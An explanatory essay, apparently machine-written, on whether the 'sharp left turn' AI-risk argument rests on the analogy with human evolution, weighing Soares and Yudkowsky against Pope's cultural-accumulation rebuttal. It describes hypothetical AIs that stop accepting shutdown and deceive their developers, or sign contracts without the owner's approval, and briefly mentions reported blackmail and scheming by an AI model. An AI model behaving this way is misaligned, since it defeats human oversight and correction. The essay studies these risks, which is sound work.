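# Does the sharp left turn argument depend on the analogy with human evolution?

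## What the sharp left turn claim says

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system's abilities spread quickly to many domains outside its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, named it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The post started a long dispute, much of it about biology, because Soares argued largely from a single case, human evolution. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans to spread their genes, and their descendants built rockets and invented contraception. Critics such as Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), answer that the leap in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

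A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as predict, plan, solve problems and act effectively. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers or users intend. A system can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a translation program that translates every sentence fluently but softens insults without telling the user is capable and slightly misaligned.

### Training, natural selection and unfamiliar situations

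A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent sets them by measuring the network's error on some examples, calculating how that error would change if each parameter were slightly different, and moving every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each parameter *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*), where *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has a single parameter *w*, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so with *η* at 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. A large language model is trained the same way, but with billions of parameters and an error that measures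 how badly it predicted the next piece of a text. Developers then usually train the model further on judgements of its answers, and much of their effort to align it goes into this later stage.

Gradient descent adjusts a network based only on what the network does on the training examples. Suppose developers train a network to recognize cows, and every cow in their photographs stands in a meadow. If the network recognizes a new cow in another meadow, it has generalized, meaning that it has applied what it learned to a case outside its training. Recognizing a cow on a beach is harder because it involves a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. A network that had learned to detect cows and one that had learned to detect large animals on grass would score equally well in training, but only the first would recognize the cow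 on the beach.

Natural selection also shapes a system by its results. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more surviving descendants become more common. Biologists measure success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread relative to others, counting the copies that its relatives pass on. Full siblings share on average half their genes by descent, as parents and offspring do. An animal that gives up two offspring to save three full siblings from death therefore increases its inclusive genetic fitness.

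Evolved organisms can also face a distribution shift. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), lists ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control as options that did not exist in the ancestral environment. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to nourishing food, and now it also leads them to ice cream. People in this debate describe an organism as aligned with natural selection to the degree that it pursues its own genetic fitness. This stretches the usual meaning of "aligned", because natural selection has no intentions.

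The two processes also differ in what they adjust. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky compare them in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but stress this difference in an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Selection works on a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases (some 750 megabytes), which has to direct the growth of an entire brain. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, and can take in far more information from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes over a thousand generations.

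### Soares's statement

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough from its training, to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would probably gain its most dangerous skills without being trained specifically in them. At the same time, its alignment would prove shallow.

In a hypothetical example, a company called OpenMind trains its AI systems in video games and simulated worlds, and at first they behave as intended. They pursue goals that the staff describe in English, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*, and give the right answers to moral dilemmas. They also let certain characters remove them from a game, which is how OpenMind teaches them to accept being switched off. Then one system undergoes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations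 were unlikely, and this training carries over to the new domains because it is about seeing the world accurately, but the training to accept shutdown does not. The system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when deception helps.

The turn Soares has in mind involves general intelligence at a dangerous level, "the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't". In a footnote, he rejects the common reading that the turn means recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself into a better AI. Self-improvement is one way the turn might happen, but humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

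The claim is also conditional. Soares expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment once they have begun to generalize very well, so good behaviour before that point is weak evidence against the claim. Soares says in advance that a language model's skill with moral questions is weak evidence either way, and accepts that sceptics are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so might seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though Soares does not specify which thresholds. The prediction is therefore hard to test as a whole, though its parts are easier to examine.

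### The restatement by researchers at DeepMind

Two months after Soares's post, four safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the prediction apart. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, found three main claims in it:

1. Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs impressively in many new domains, without training or tuning for them.
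2. Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems fail during this transition, because the new system gets its abilities from something new or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
3. Humans cannot step in to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

The claim about capabilities has two optional additions, each of which would increase the danger. Abilities in different domains might all generalize at the same time, and they might do so in one discrete jump instead of continuously. The claim about human intervention has two versions. People may miss the transition because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention, or they may notice it but fail to solve the alignment problem in time.

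Krakovna and colleagues also propose mechanisms by which capabilities could spread far, and do so abruptly. Capabilities could spread far if much of the useful learning and reasoning happened outside gradient descent. A system might write notes to itself and build on them from task to task, or training might find a general method of learning that replaces separate tricks for separate domains. The jump could be abrupt if a system improves steadily at many skills but can't use them well until it gains one more. Their example of a missing skill is situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own place in the world and of how its training and deployment work. Such a jump would not require any change to the parameters. A few worked examples in a prompt can bring out an ability that a language model already had, and a new piece of knowledge might do the same on a larger scale. These are conjectures,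 and the post offers no experiments to support them.

A later review note on the post compares its list with the group's broader account of AI risk. The broader account includes the far-reaching capabilities and the human failure to intervene, but not the simultaneous and discontinuous jumps, and it needs only a weaker version of the claim that alignment techniques stop working. So a person can expect serious trouble from AI without expecting a sharp left turn.

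### Suddenness and the gap

This list contains two separate claims. The suddenness claim is that general capability increases abruptly, too fast for gradual correction. It corresponds to the optional discrete jump and the version of human failure in which events move too quickly. The generalization gap claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. It combines the points that capabilities generalize far and that alignment techniques fail, and it does not involve speed.

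An AI that keeps a small firm's accounts might be trained to ask the owner before it moves any money. Over ten years of small updates, it learns to draft contracts, then to negotiate with suppliers, then to plan the firm's investments. It still asks before every bank transfer, but it signs a five-year lease without asking, since a signature is not a transfer, and later commits the firm to a large order in the same way. The AI gained its skills gradually, but its habit of asking still did not extend to the new domains. If a single update had instead given it all these abilities overnight, and it had asked the owner before every lease, order and investment from the next morning on, the gain would have been sudden without opening a gap between its skills and its habit of asking.

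In the slow version, the owner discovers the lease and complains, and the developers have time to fix the fault before the system is negotiating anything bigger. This extra time doesn't help if the faults stay hidden or if each repair covers only the case that prompted it. In the overnight version, there is no time for repairs. None turn out to be needed, but the owner could not have known that the evening before. The sharp left turn itself combines the overnight gain with the unauthorized lease, at a scale where one mistake may be impossible to repair.

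Soares asserts both claims and describes capabilities that "leap forward". *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, a review of his post, takes the prediction seriously without tying it to a leap. It treats the prediction as a claim about what happens inside a network during training, where a loose collection of rules of thumb gives way to a single coherent pursuer of goals. The change might be gradual, or it might resemble grokking, in which a network that has long relied on memorized answers switches rather abruptly to a general solution. In either case, the new goals could differ from the old ones, which would open the gap.

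The evidence from biology divides the same way. The speed at which humans surpassed other animals is relevant to suddenness, while the question of whether modern people still serve their genetic fitness is relevant to the gap. An objection can therefore defeat one use of the human case without affecting the other.

### Three ways to depend on an example

The question of whether an argument depends on an analogy is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes between using analogies to discover ideas and using them to justify ideas, but warns that the distinction is often unclear. An analogy may also make an argument easier to follow without supporting it.

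Charles Darwin's comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals can illustrate all three. If pigeon breeders merely gave Darwin the idea, the fact that breeders have aims and nature has none would not affect whether the theory is true. Fossils and the distribution of species would settle that. In a letter of 1860, though, Darwin gave the comparison some weight as evidence. He wrote that it made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against a large number of facts. Some scholars dispute this reading of his reasoning. A biology teacher who mentions dog breeds today is using the comparison only to explain the theory, which rests on other grounds. If the pupils find dogs confusing, the teacher can choose another example.

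If human evolution merely gave people the idea of the sharp left turn, the argument depends on the analogy only historically, and that origin doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Some people who like the comparison value it because it draws attention to features of AI training that might produce misalignment. After that, one can stop thinking about evolution and examine the training directly.

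If human evolution is used as evidence, the sharp left turn argument depends on the analogy and weakens with every relevant difference between evolution and AI development. The inference is that the two processes are alike in certain respects, so because capabilities outran alignment in human evolution, they probably will in AI development too. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate about AI risk, defends this inference by saying that humans are "our only example" of an outer optimization process that produced a general intelligence inside it. A single example can be informative, but how much we can infer from it depends on why things happened as they did. A commenter on Soares's post observes that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development. The human example therefore cannot show which methods will fail without an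 analysis of those differences.

Some differences between evolution and machine learning don't affect the sharp left turn argument. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as “optimisers”* lists several differences, including that nature contains no explicit statement of what fitness is, whereas a programmer can write down the error a network should reduce. A commenter replied that evolution also gave humans toenails and machine learning did not, but that a difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. The post's author agreed that the listed differences were not an argument against the sharp left turn.

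The same post argues that the evolutionary comparison weakened Soares's case, and that he could have argued for the turn without it. On this view, human evolution is only an illustration, so the argument doesn't depend on the analogy, and even a complete refutation of the comparison would not affect the conclusion. But the conclusion then rests entirely on a separate argument. Soares's post contains the beginnings of one, a short passage on why many kinds of training should teach the same lessons about how to think well but not the same lessons about what to want.

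## The argument from human evolution

Two documents from 2022 contain the argument from human evolution in the form that people still debate. One is Soares's post. The other is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI far smarter than humans will kill everyone. It stands on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work. Neither text lays the argument out step by step, but together they supply five premises:

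1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. These apes came to behave in ways that promoted their fitness, but they did so out of hunger, sexual desire and similar drives, with no idea of fitness.
3. General intelligence then appeared. It soon took humans as far as the Moon, although selection had never favoured skill at building rockets.
4. Humans became able to understand genetic fitness but did not begin to pursue it. They kept their old drives and invented contraception.
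5. Gradient descent is, like natural selection, an outer search that rewards results. It changes a system from outside and keeps whatever scores well, however the system achieves the score.

The conclusion is that if gradient descent produces a generally intelligent AI, its abilities will probably also extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour will not.

The argument often circulates in a shorter form. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which criticizes the argument, summarizes it roughly like this: the "goal" of evolution is for animals to copy their genes as much as possible, humans do not want that, people develop AIs in a similar way, and so AIs will not share the goal that people set them. This version leaves out the part about rockets, so it contains nothing about how far or how fast abilities spread and can support only the alignment half of the generalization gap claim.

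### Hunger before understanding

The premise about fitness gives natural selection the equivalent of a training target. The premise alone isn't evidence of suddenness or a gap, but it affects how much the rest of the story can prove. Yudkowsky stresses that the target was simple and exact, and that selection optimized ancestral humans for it "and nothing else". If even that failed to produce minds that care about the target, training for a looser target, such as being helpful to users, seems less likely to succeed. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues instead that a network trained to classify pictures should be more likely to end up simply doing what its developers rewarded, because they reward the same thing from start to finish, which natural selection did not do.

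The premise about drives illustrates how selection can produce a crude drive instead of a concern for fitness. Soares points out that apes could not have eaten or mated for the sake of fitness, because an ape cannot work out how a meal helps spread its genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page by Soares and Yudkowsky in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with squirrels. Many ancestors of today's squirrels died in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over time the urge grew into a compulsion. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, and it might then remember more of its hiding places. (In a few studies, squirrels left more than 70 percent of their nuts unrecovered.) But it would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating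 and the links between them, and squirrels had to survive the winter without one. Selection arrived at the cruder drive, which was easier to find and worked at once.

Soares and Yudkowsky expect something similar from gradient descent, and suggest that chatbots flatter their users partly because training has given them a drive of this kind. A language model, though, learns a great deal about the world from text, including what people mean by helpfulness, before its developers train it to be helpful, so it doesn't have to act before it can understand. Another of Soares and Yudkowsky's arguments still applies. The training examples fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" equally well, so even an AI that plans ahead could learn either.

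### Rockets and the bend in the curve

The premise about rockets bears on both claims because it concerns how far and how fast human abilities spread. As for how far, Soares observes that the Moon landing did not require many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off. Brains that selection had shaped for foraging could also do orbital mechanics. This supports the capabilities half of the gap claim, because it is evidence that an outer search can produce abilities far outside anything it rewarded.

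Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, adds that humans created most of the unfamiliar situations themselves. They could generate ideas, select the better ones and build on them, and this worked in seventeenth-century physics and again in modern biotechnology. Inventions made this way, from nuclear weapons to video games, changed the world in which people made choices. If an AI's own abilities cause the distribution shift, its developers can't prevent the shift just by keeping the AI's surroundings the same.

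Soares brings up speed in response to people who expect that, before a small team builds an AI able to kill everyone, a government or another large body will have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep the newcomer in check. Soares replies that progress was not that smooth in the one real example of intelligence emerging. When humans arrived, the curves for what animals could do became "sharply kinked". With machines, humans far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. Soares mentions three likely replies but declines to argue with them: that natural selection was not an intelligent optimizer, that humans were not so far above the trend, and that their advantage was only culture.

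How sudden the human leap in ability looks depends on the timescale. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and nobody flew until the balloons of 1783. On a graph of the whole history of life, the species and its aircraft appear at practically the same point and the curve bends sharply, but on a graph of the species alone, human airspeed stays at zero for more than 99.9 percent of the time. The leap was sudden compared with natural selection, which needs many generations to respond. For AI, the relevant comparison is between how fast a system's abilities grow and how fast developers can notice a fault and retrain the system, and human evolution provides no measurement of that.

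Yudkowsky argues from the slowness of selection that alignment failures will come late and together. He describes a 50,000-year "takeoff" of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, with farming about 40,000 years in. Farming did not immediately break the link between what people wanted and how well they reproduced. Contraception came in a burst of technology near the end, when people were also reflecting on themselves more and absorbing more from their culture. Many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. At 25 years to a generation, the takeoff lasted 2,000 generations and the past century only four. On this account, an observer who checked human alignment at any point in the first 40,000 years would have found little wrong.

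That is evidence about timing from a single case, which Yudkowsky calls "our one data point". He expects readers to object that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for example because it has less of an information bottleneck. He answers that they are relying on cases where an outer search never produced a general intelligence and ignoring the only case where it did. He also cites an example of fast progress in AI, the DeepMind program AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero only played board games, so it doesn't show abilities spreading to new domains.

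### Understanding fitness without wanting it

The contraception premise is evidence for the gap mainly because modern people limit their families knowingly. A person who has read some biology could, in theory, treat every meal and every love affair as a means to genetic fitness. Humans are intelligent enough to live this way but don't want to. In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures who do live this way. They don't bother with sex that involves birth control, and grandmothers look after their grandchildren but kill themselves once they become a net burden.

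Soares argues that intelligent people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. As humans became more intelligent, they corrected their errors about the world but saw nothing to correct in their desires. If this is right, human evolution is an example of the generalization gap, however slowly human intelligence developed.

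The asymmetry also helps explain why Soares gives little weight to good behaviour before the turn. Chimpanzees follow and learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat for the sake of fitness. Soares similarly expects scores on alignment measures to rise and create a false sense of security.

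People dispute whether humans have departed from fitness. Soares, in *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers*, calls it a reasonable counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness. If humans have departed from fitness, that one case is enough to prove that a process which selects things by some criterion can produce things with other goals. Yudkowsky uses it this way against proposals that assume thorough training will make an AI want exactly what the training rewards. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that selection can have this result, but it argues that evolution can support no stronger conclusion.

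The argument depends on the premise about gradient descent to show that a sharp left turn probably will happen, not just that it can. Human evolution provides no evidence for that premise, which is partly a claim about AI training and needs evidence from AI training.

### OpenMind in the place of natural selection

Soares applies the human case to AI training in a story about an imaginary company called OpenMind. The company corresponds to natural selection, its games and simulated worlds to the ancestral environment, and the AI's trained habit of accepting shutdown to hunger. The staff see good behaviour everywhere and conclude that they "lucked out". Soares assumes here that training resembles natural selection, and does not argue for it. He also grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such difficulties and adjust the training.

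The two stories also differ in what happens to the original drives. Humans kept their hunger and sexual desire when they became intelligent, but their situation changed, and these drives no longer led so reliably to more descendants. OpenMind's system loses its trained habit of accepting shutdown, because that habit conflicts with whatever else it is trying to achieve. Soares expects this on the general ground that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running. The human case only weakly supports this expectation, since the drives that selection gave humans largely survived the increase in intelligence. An AI that resembled humans in this respect would still accept shutdown after the turn, although its other trained habits might have harmful effects in new situations.

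### The mechanism and its example

Soares calls the human case "the central analogy" and presents it before discussing why capabilities in general should spread further than alignment. He says he is summarizing his point instead of arguing for it. Yudkowsky's entry on the gap begins with the mechanism. When a system's false beliefs lead to failed predictions, training corrects them, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal that earns good scores in training. Yudkowsky then offers hominids as an instance of this "very abstract story" and expects the same of outer searches such as natural selection and gradient descent. His reasoning would still be complete without the hominids, though it would have no example.

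Other arguments in the list rely more on evolution. Yudkowsky claims that training on a precise target does not produce a mind that pursues that target. He cites human evolution as "the only case we know about" and adds that there seem to be deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. He also claims that many safeguards will fail at once after a fast gain in capability, and his main support for this is the human case. His argument for the gap therefore depends less on evolution than his argument for suddenness does.

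A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends the gap argument similarly. If training adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, the score doesn't show how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer how the system will behave in other situations. The commenter writes that evolution is evidence for this argument, and perhaps the central example of it, but that the argument doesn't refer to evolution.

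### Evolution in the 2025 book

The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes natural selection as the book's primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail. Soares and Yudkowsky recognize that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and in *Resources for Chapter 4* they list the differences among the questions that the chapter covers.

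In the online supplement, they sometimes begin with an example that isn't from biology. On a page about why training might produce unintended goals, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might acquire a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in a more intelligent AI with more options. They turn to humans only after this example, pointing out that people mostly reacted with indifference to the invention of sperm and egg banks but will happily queue for a new video game.

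In a note to the same page, Soares and Yudkowsky report an online poll that asked more than 1,500 people about an offer from a "shady superbeing". For one dollar, it would arrange for a million children around the world next year to each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49 percent refused. Soares and Yudkowsky equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is equivalent to about 43,500 children. When the price was $10,000, the share who accepted fell to 30 percent. Soares and Yudkowsky advise against taking the polls too seriously, because Yudkowsky's followers are not a representative sample and some people may simply have distrusted the superbeing. The polls are at best weak evidence that many people do not value the spread of their genes for its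 own sake.

The supplement also contains evidence from AI systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that we can't tell from an AI's helpfulness in ordinary use whether it deeply wants to help or has stranger drives that happen to produce the same behaviour. They therefore look at unusual cases, such as blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

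*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* is where Soares and Yudkowsky come closest to saying whether their argument needs the analogy with evolution. They describe a stage of squirrel-like drives as just one way things could go wrong, and expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, "including methods that have no direct parallel in biology". If they are right, the argument doesn't need the analogy. On the same page, however, they write that AI developers are in the role of natural selection and not of an engineer, which is the strongest form of the analogy. The barn example also shows only that an AI could acquire unintended motives, not how far those motives would diverge from the intended ones once the AI became much more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky still use humans as their example of a case where that divergence has already happened.

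## The case that accumulated culture explains the human leap

Soares and Yudkowsky treat the human leap as an example of what happens when an outer search produces general intelligence. Pope attributes the leap to one cause, cultural accumulation, which is the build-up of knowledge over generations through teaching, imitation and records. He thinks this cause could not produce a similar leap in AI training. His essay won a first prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, for essays that might change its views on AI. Pope mainly argues against the suddenness claim, but his argument also bears on how far an AI's abilities will spread.

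### Two kinds of generation

Pope begins with one generation of an ordinary animal species. Over their lives, the animals learn where the water is, which plants make them sick and which neighbours to avoid. Together, their brains go through many billions of small learning steps. When they die, everything they learned disappears, and the species keeps only the slight shift that selection made in its mix of genes. Pope simplifies here, since some animals pick up habits from their elders.

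A human generation goes through the same stages, but people also pass some of what they know to their children before they die, so each generation has better material to learn from than the last. A child who grows up among potters learns in a few years which kinds of clay crack in the fire, which may have taken the village centuries to find out. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which developers train one neural network on the outputs of another.

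Pope holds that the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient, and that this made little difference until culture could preserve what those brains learned. He attributes the breadth of human ability to the lessons that culture accumulated. On this account, the Moon landing is weaker evidence of what brains that evolved for foraging can do, because its engineers had inherited centuries of physics. If Pope is right, the human case gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to jump into domains for which it has no training data.

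### How much faster culture moves

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years contain about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates for every one that natural selection makes. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, that leaves the equivalent of 126,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

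The calculation has the form

*R* = *u* × *T* × *f* × *v*

where *u* is the number of brain updates per second, *T* the length of a generation in seconds, *f* the fraction of learning that culture keeps, and *v* the value of one brain update, measured in generations of selection. Pope's figure sets *v* to 1. He considers this cautious, because brains probably learn by a better method than selection, but he offers no measurement. It is a strange exchange rate. One brain update might slightly improve a person's grip on a cup, while one generation of selection changes gene frequencies across a species. Still, the argument can absorb a large error. If a brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection, culture is still 126 times faster, and the advantage vanishes only when *v* falls to about 1 in 126,000.

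The fraction that culture keeps is also a guess, and it cannot have been constant. At Pope's rate, each human generation adds as much as 2 million years of selection would. *Homo sapiens* has had some 15,000 generations, and for most of them nobody farmed, wrote or worked metal. So either culture kept far less than one part in 10,000 for a very long time, or stored knowledge took a long time to turn into new abilities. Pope's explanation allows for either, since people presumably became better at preserving knowledge as they settled in larger groups and began to write. But the estimate then describes fairly recent humans better than the beginning of the leap.

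It also counts only one brain. Counting the whole population would raise the number of updates enormously, but a thousand people who each learn to light a fire add little more to culture than one person does.

### Why discarding learners sets up a leap

Natural selection acting on brains is a two-level optimization process. A slow outer search designs learners, and each learner runs a much faster learning process of its own. Pope argues that such a process must produce a leap if it at first starts every learner from scratch and discards each one after a single step of the outer search, but later lets learners build on their predecessors' work.

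To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a lifetime of learning gives an adult 1,000,000 units of skill, and that selection adds 1 unit per generation. After a hundred generations, adults have gained 100 units. Now suppose each generation also hands down a thousandth of what it learns. This adds 1,000 units per generation to the 1 from selection, so a hundred generations gain 100,100 units. Progress is about a thousand times faster, although nobody learns any faster. The size of the leap depends on how much learning was previously lost between generations.

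Pope finds no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than dividing it among millions of small networks, letting each learn for a while, and keeping only a slight improvement in the design. In his view, they have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn". His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it did not have to tune the design at full size. Pope doubts that all the tuning used as much computation as the final run.

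One objection is that developers usually train each new model from scratch, so its predecessor's learning also seems to be lost. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computation than the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth of what the newest one uses. Even perfect reuse of their training would therefore add only about 11 percent. With a factor of three, it would add 50 percent. Both are far less than humans gained from accumulated culture.

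### Landmines as hubcaps

Pope lists what a developer would have to do to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism:

1. Deliberately build a learner inside the system whose own training objective contains nothing about human values. The brain learns from prediction errors and rewards, and its objective likewise contains nothing about genetic fitness.
2. Give this inner learner about a billion times more optimization than the outer process that designs it.
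3. Let it run without supervision, limits or correction. Natural selection does not step in when an animal learns something that will reduce its fitness.

He thinks this would be bad engineering even for a developer who cared only about capabilities. One two-level method that researchers have tried, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all the inner-loop computation and got about the same performance.

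Only the billionfold disparity is needed for the leap. The other two conditions concern what the learner ends up pursuing and whether anyone corrects it, and a developer could get both wrong without creating that disparity. The list therefore shows how unlikely a repeat of the human leap is, but capabilities could still outpace alignment in other ways.

The essay draws an analogy with engineers who are trying to build a very reliable car. None of their prototypes has ever exploded, but someone warns that larger models will, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers then discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with landmines in place of hubcaps. Pope argues that the engineers can learn almost nothing from EVO-Inc.'s explosions. Their own cars' fuel tanks might still catch fire in a crash, but studying EVO-Inc.'s wreckage would lead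 them to armour the wheels instead of protecting the tanks.

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, we should not cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. This reasoning is sound when people use the leap as evidence, but weaker when they use it as an illustration, since an exploding car can help explain what an explosion is, whatever caused it. The argument also assumes that culture explains almost the whole leap and that nothing in AI development plays the role culture played. Both assumptions are open to challenge, as Jan Kulveit and Zvi Mowshowitz show in their replies.

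### Two routes to fast progress

Pope thinks AI progress could still be fast. AI systems might come to do AI research, so that better systems produce better research, which in turn produces better systems. He would expect progress to speed up sharply at about the point where they contribute more than people do. AI systems might also seek out their own training data. One could improve at bioengineering, for example, by repeatedly running and analysing experiments, much faster than human scientists do.

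Automated research differs from the human leap because it changes the design of the learner. Brain architecture changed very little while culture took off, and people have never been able to redesign their own brains, so the human leap involved no such feedback loop. Data gathering is more like culture, since each system learns from what the previous one produced. Pope considers it the riskier of the two, because models get their values mostly from data, and many such cycles might move those values away from human ones. But he sees no previously wasted learning that it could put to use. He also expects a system to need fresh data from any domain it is to master, just as physicists can take a theory only so far without experiments.

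He therefore expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human leap and to produce less general abilities. He also expects that developers can study both in advance by experimenting on existing systems, and that most alignment methods will keep working. But he does not estimate how fast either route would be, and a feedback loop can become very fast without a reserve. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits into two years. Hardware shortages and slow experiments would interfere with real research long before then, but the absence of a reserve still rules out only one way for progress to be sudden.

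### Whether AI development has a reserve

Pope's premise is that AI research has no hidden "~billion resource overhang", meaning a vast stock of resources that can't be used because a single piece is missing. He wrote this in 2023, and companies have since published data that can partly test it. On a graph, progress from an overhang can look like ordinary fast progress. But with an overhang, the resources exist before the jump, one change makes them usable, and progress slows again once they are used up.

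In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words in a test text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities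 of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next word.

The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

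This break plausibly did release a reserve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's interpretation, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used computing power it had lacked a working method to use. Data from Anthropic fit this interpretation fairly well. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The companies used different test data, so their loss curves aren't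 directly comparable.

Such a reserve would contain about two years of one company's work. The sevenfold figure is not directly comparable with Pope's 100,000, because loss falls roughly with the logarithm of training resources. If a drop of 0.022 took a doubling of resources, a drop of 0.156 would take 7.1 doublings, or a factor of about 140. If the drop of 0.022 took a tripling instead, the factor would be about 2,400. These factors are hypothetical and would include bigger training runs as well as better methods. They are much larger than seven but far below a billion.

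Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better methods more directly. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the results may understate the gains at the frontier, because some innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

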